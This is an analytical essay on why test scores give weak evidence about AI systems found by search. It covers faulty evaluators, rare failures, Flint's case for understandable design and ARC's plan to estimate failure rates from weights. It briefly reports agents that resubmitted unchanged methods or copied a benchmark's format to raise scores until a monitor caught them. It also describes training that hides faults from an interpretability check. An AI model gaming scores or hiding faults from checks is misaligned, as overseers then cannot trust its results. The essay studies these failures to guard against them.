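Some evaluators are less noisy. In the team's experiments on mathematical bounds, a computer could check each answer exactly. They also ran searches on ten hard optimisation problems whose scores varied little between runs, so they didn't need a cascade. With 50 programs per problem, random search and their sequential method each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Noisy scores therefore can't fully explain why the elaborate system failed to beat simple ones.

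### Faults in the evaluator

Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct a faulty evaluator. Suppose each candidate has a 0.5% chance of containing a bug that gives a language model access to the token it is supposed to predict, and the automatic checks miss it. Among 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one has the bug is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or 99.3%. A candidate with the bug would get an almost perfect score every time, so the search would select it and repeating the test would not reveal the error.

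In Anthropic's search for training methods, some agents resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a higher score by chance. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, submitting the same method ten times and keeping the highest score would add about 4.6 points on average without improving the method. The agents that copied a benchmark's format could likewise raise their scores without making the model behave better elsewhere.

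These tricks did little damage there because a monitor caught them. Scores alone wouldn't have exposed them, since a resubmitted method with a luckier score looks just like an improved one.

Requiring a written explanation of each design isn't enough either. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems that do research, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A design could then score well for reasons unrelated to its description. Someone might notice this by reading the code, or by removing the part that supposedly matters and finding that the score doesn't change.

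A faulty evaluator can also mislead people who design from a mechanism hypothesis. But they are less likely to come across the fault by accident because they try fewer candidates, and they may become suspicious when a design scores much higher than their hypothesis predicts. A pure black-box search has no such prediction to compare against, so it selects the highest-scoring candidate even when the score is implausibly high.

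### Equal scores and different behaviour

Even when test scores are accurate, two systems with the same score can answer many questions differently. If each answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, they might make the same 50 mistakes or 50 entirely different ones. In the second case, they disagree on 100 questions, a tenth of the test. The scores put no limit on how often they disagree on questions outside the test.

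Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* describes a related argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A finite dataset doesn't contain enough information to single out one model, so many models will usually perform almost as well as the best. Rudin concludes that at least one of them is likely to be simple enough for people to understand. But the argument also implies that models that perform about equally well on the dataset may behave differently on inputs it doesn't contain.

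In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier many times, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost equal accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed much more on some kinds of damaged image, such as pixelated ones. All the copies had the same design, so even a perfect choice of design wouldn't have determined how the trained system would handle those images.

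Differences between designs can be more predictable. For example, one version of the five-layer sequence model might use full attention in every layer, and another might use window attention that covers the latest 512 tokens, including the current one. Each layer of the windowed version can reach back at most 511 tokens, so all five together can reach back at most 2,555. If every test text is shorter than that, the two versions may well score the same. On a text of 10,000 tokens, the windowed version can't answer a question at the end about a name that appears only at the start. A reader can work this out from the design without running a test, but not from the scores on the shorter texts.

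The conditions of use can also differ from those of the test, as when agents trained with MAPPO in Overcooked had to cook with unfamiliar partners. Testing under more conditions helps, but a team has to think of conditions such as damaged images, long texts and unfamiliar partners before it can add them to its evaluator. Even a team that found its design by black-box search can use a mechanism hypothesis to identify conditions that might break the system.

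### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are unacceptable even if they are very rare, and a perfect score doesn't rule them out. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

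A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure might still fail in up to 0.3% of cases. If it handles a million requests a day, that would be up to 3,000 daily failures. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to choose between two reliable designs, even when one fails ten times as often as the other. Suppose one fails once in 1,000 cases and the other once in 10,000. On a test of 1,000 cases, the worse design has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the better one has a 90% chance.

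The bound requires that the tests resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and that nobody chose the system for passing them. A search violates the second condition. If 100 designs each fail 4% of the time, each has only about a 2% chance of passing 100 tests, but there is an 82% chance that at least one will. Applying the bound to a design chosen this way would give a limit of 3%, which is below its true failure rate. The team needs to run 100 new tests on the chosen design before it can apply the bound.

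### Flint's case for understanding

Flint's main argument in *Search versus design* (2020) is that tests alone can justify trust only in simple artefacts. He imagines someone who needs a program to sort lists of whole numbers, has never heard of sorting algorithms, and knows that one wrong answer would kill many people. She could train a neural network or write an algorithm from scratch.

Sorting lists of numbers suits machine learning unusually well. The person training the network knows exactly what a correct answer looks like, can generate unlimited examples, and understands the full range of possible inputs. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would still refuse to use it, because the tests contain a longest list and a largest number, and the results don't show what happens with longer lists or larger numbers. Before trusting the network, he would try to work out what each part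 does, write this down as a simpler program, and check whether that program sorts correctly.

One simple hand-written sorting algorithm takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those it has already sorted. If the first ten numbers are in order, inserting the eleventh correctly leaves eleven in order, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. This argument covers lists of any length, which no number of tests could do.

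Flint thinks people normally make artefacts understandable while they build them. He describes design as a loop between construction, in which people put materials together and learn how they behave, and factorisation, in which they rearrange the result into parts that each have a short, accurate description. For example, a programmer might write long code to find the lowest point of a curve, turn it into a function, and then remember only what the function does. Too much construction produces something nobody can follow. People who fix the parts before building anything base them on a mistaken understanding of the problem.

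On this account, search constructs a system without factorising it into parts that people can understand. It evaluates candidates, but nothing in the process favours understandable ones, and most programs that work are tangled. Flint contrasts a car, which people can take apart and explain piece by piece, with a tree, which biologists still don't fully understand after centuries of study. He points out that the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft based partly on test flights and partly on the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

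He also took notes every ten minutes while writing a small program over about five hours. A Google service returned an error code that usually means access was refused. He spent some time changing how his program logged in before experiments showed that the service returned the same code for projects that didn't exist yet. This is one programmer's informal record, but it illustrates a limit of his argument, since a simple description can be wrong and people often need tests to find out.

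The sorting example also sets a very high standard. Sensible engineers wouldn't let lives depend on a single sorted list, and people sort long lists badly. A network that had passed several million tests on lists like those it would have to sort would be safer than a person doing the same job. Flint is most convincing about properties that must hold every time, including in untested conditions. Tests alone may be enough for a complicated system whose mistakes do little harm and whose tests closely match its use, such as lecture transcription. So complexity matters less than Flint suggests, and the harm a failure would do and the match between tests and use matter more.

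### Training a system to be understandable

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Flint had distinguished too sharply between explaining a network afterwards and building it to be understandable. A tool for inspecting finished networks can also serve as a training objective. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* distinguishes between inspecting a trained model, rewarding a model for transparency during training, and giving it an architecture that is easier to understand. *Transparency Trichotomy* makes the same distinction and discusses how well each method would scale to larger models and more data, which depends partly on how much human judgement the method needs.

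The reply shows that search can select for understandability if people can measure it and add it to the score. Goodfire's plan to use interpretability tools to shape training is a more recent version of this idea.

But the measure then becomes part of the evaluator and can be faulty in the same way. Suppose 10% of networks contain a hidden fault and a tool detects 90% of these faults with no false alarms. Discarding the networks it flags would reduce the share with a hidden fault to about 1%. Training networks to pass the tool's check is riskier, because gradient descent adjusts the weights until the tool detects nothing, which it can do by removing the fault or by moving it where the tool can't detect it.

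An experiment by Wu and colleagues, discussed by Flint, shows how a measure can fail to capture what it is meant to. They trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would closely match each network's answers. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in 85 to 90% of test cases. The training made the network's outputs easier to imitate, but it didn't make the network work like a decision tree internally. A doctor also couldn't use the tree to understand the other 10 to 15% of cases, where the network gave the opposite answer.

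Flint would prefer a process that builds a system and its explanation together, piece by piece. He wants researchers to automate this process so that it can benefit from growing computing power, as search does. He doesn't know how to automate it, and he considers factorisation the more mysterious half of the process. Searching over pairs of systems and explanations wouldn't be enough, because the search might select explanations just because people find them convincing.

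### Trust in a design and trust in a trained system

People can understand a design completely and still not understand what the system learns in training. Suppose that, as Byrnes expects, people write a learning algorithm that they can follow line by line. The algorithm reads a library of books and learns concepts that its programmers don't have. Understanding the algorithm doesn't reveal what those concepts are or what the system will do with them. If a system discovers things people don't know, some of its content will be opaque to them at first, however they arrived at its design.

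A search can return a design that people understand. Lion came from an evolutionary search, and its whole update rule fits into a few short equations. ASI-ARCH's layers are Python code that any programmer can read. Flint's description of search as producing tangles fits these cases less well, partly because language models trained on human code tend to divide their own code into named functions, and partly because people simplified Lion after the search found it.

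DiscoRL's learning rule is itself a neural network, so a team that trains an agent with it has an opaque design as well as opaque weights. This matters most for a system that keeps learning after release, because the team can't read the rule to find out how new experience will change the system's behaviour and has to rely on tests of the rule in other environments.

If a design is readable, people can establish some facts about the system that hold whatever its weights are, such as the 2,555-token limit on the model with window attention. Somebody who read the code could establish the same limit if a search had found the design. Such facts are mostly about what a system can't do. They seldom guarantee that it will do the right thing within its abilities, because that depends on the weights.

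The choice between black-box search and mechanism-based design has less effect on how far people can trust a trained system than it might seem. People designed the transformer and published the design in full, but nobody can tell from a trained transformer's weights how it will answer an unusual request. A hypothesis about the architecture's mechanism may still help researchers decide where to look inside the trained network, but to trust the network, they need evidence about what it has learned.

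### Estimating failure from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to get such evidence from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the project, describes the plan. Throughout training, researchers would record the structure being added to the network. They would use this record to improve an estimator, a program that reads the weights and a description of the inputs and calculates how often the network would fail catastrophically. Further training would then reduce the estimate. In principle this could work even if no test had ever produced a failure, which would avoid the 3/$n$ limit.

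ARC wants its estimators to be "mechanistic", by which it roughly means that they never assume unexamined behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The account illustrates this with the problem of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, where each number is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number.

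Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of 2<sup>30</sup> numbers and their values add up to 40. Sampling would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate the average at 0.04. A mechanistic estimate could start by assuming that the values behave like independent coin flips, so that the unchecked numbers contribute zero. It would then divide 40 by 2<sup>30</sup>, which gives about 0.00000004. If the assumption is right, the true average will typically be about 0.00003 above or below zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate could be very bad, and somebody would have to supply the missing structure.

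ARC conjectures that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that, averaged over random weights, does at least as well as sampling. Its best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention or recurrence. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output for random inputs, with less computation than sampling would need for the same accuracy. It calculates the mean, the variance and more detailed features of the signal's distribution at one layer, then uses them to calculate the same quantities at the next. Kaiming He and colleagues used a similar calculation to derive the variance $2/n$, but they averaged over all possible starting weights, whereas ARC's algorithm uses the weights of a particular network.

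This result is still a long way from estimating the failure rate of a language model. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, and training makes weights far from random. The algorithm also estimates an average output, while a catastrophic failure might occur once in a million cases, so an estimate with an error of one in a thousand would be useless.

ARC's approach to trained networks assumes that surprising behaviour always has a structural cause that somebody could point out to the estimator. According to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Reading the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no practical analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an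 algorithm in this way, inspecting them after training would not reveal it, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

ARC accepts that it can't avoid sampling altogether. Analysing a network won't reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so researchers have to learn that from real requests. ARC argues that this is safe because nothing has optimised the requests to look good, whereas gradient descent has optimised the network to look good throughout training. The same reasoning applies to a system chosen by search, whose score is weak evidence because the search selected it for that score.

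This problem returns in the last step of ARC's plan, which uses training to reduce the estimated failure rate. The estimator then acts as an evaluator, and training may exploit its errors. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during this training, which is harder than being accurate on average. The plan would also need a precise mathematical definition of which outcomes are good or bad, and the account calls this the most neglected part of the work.
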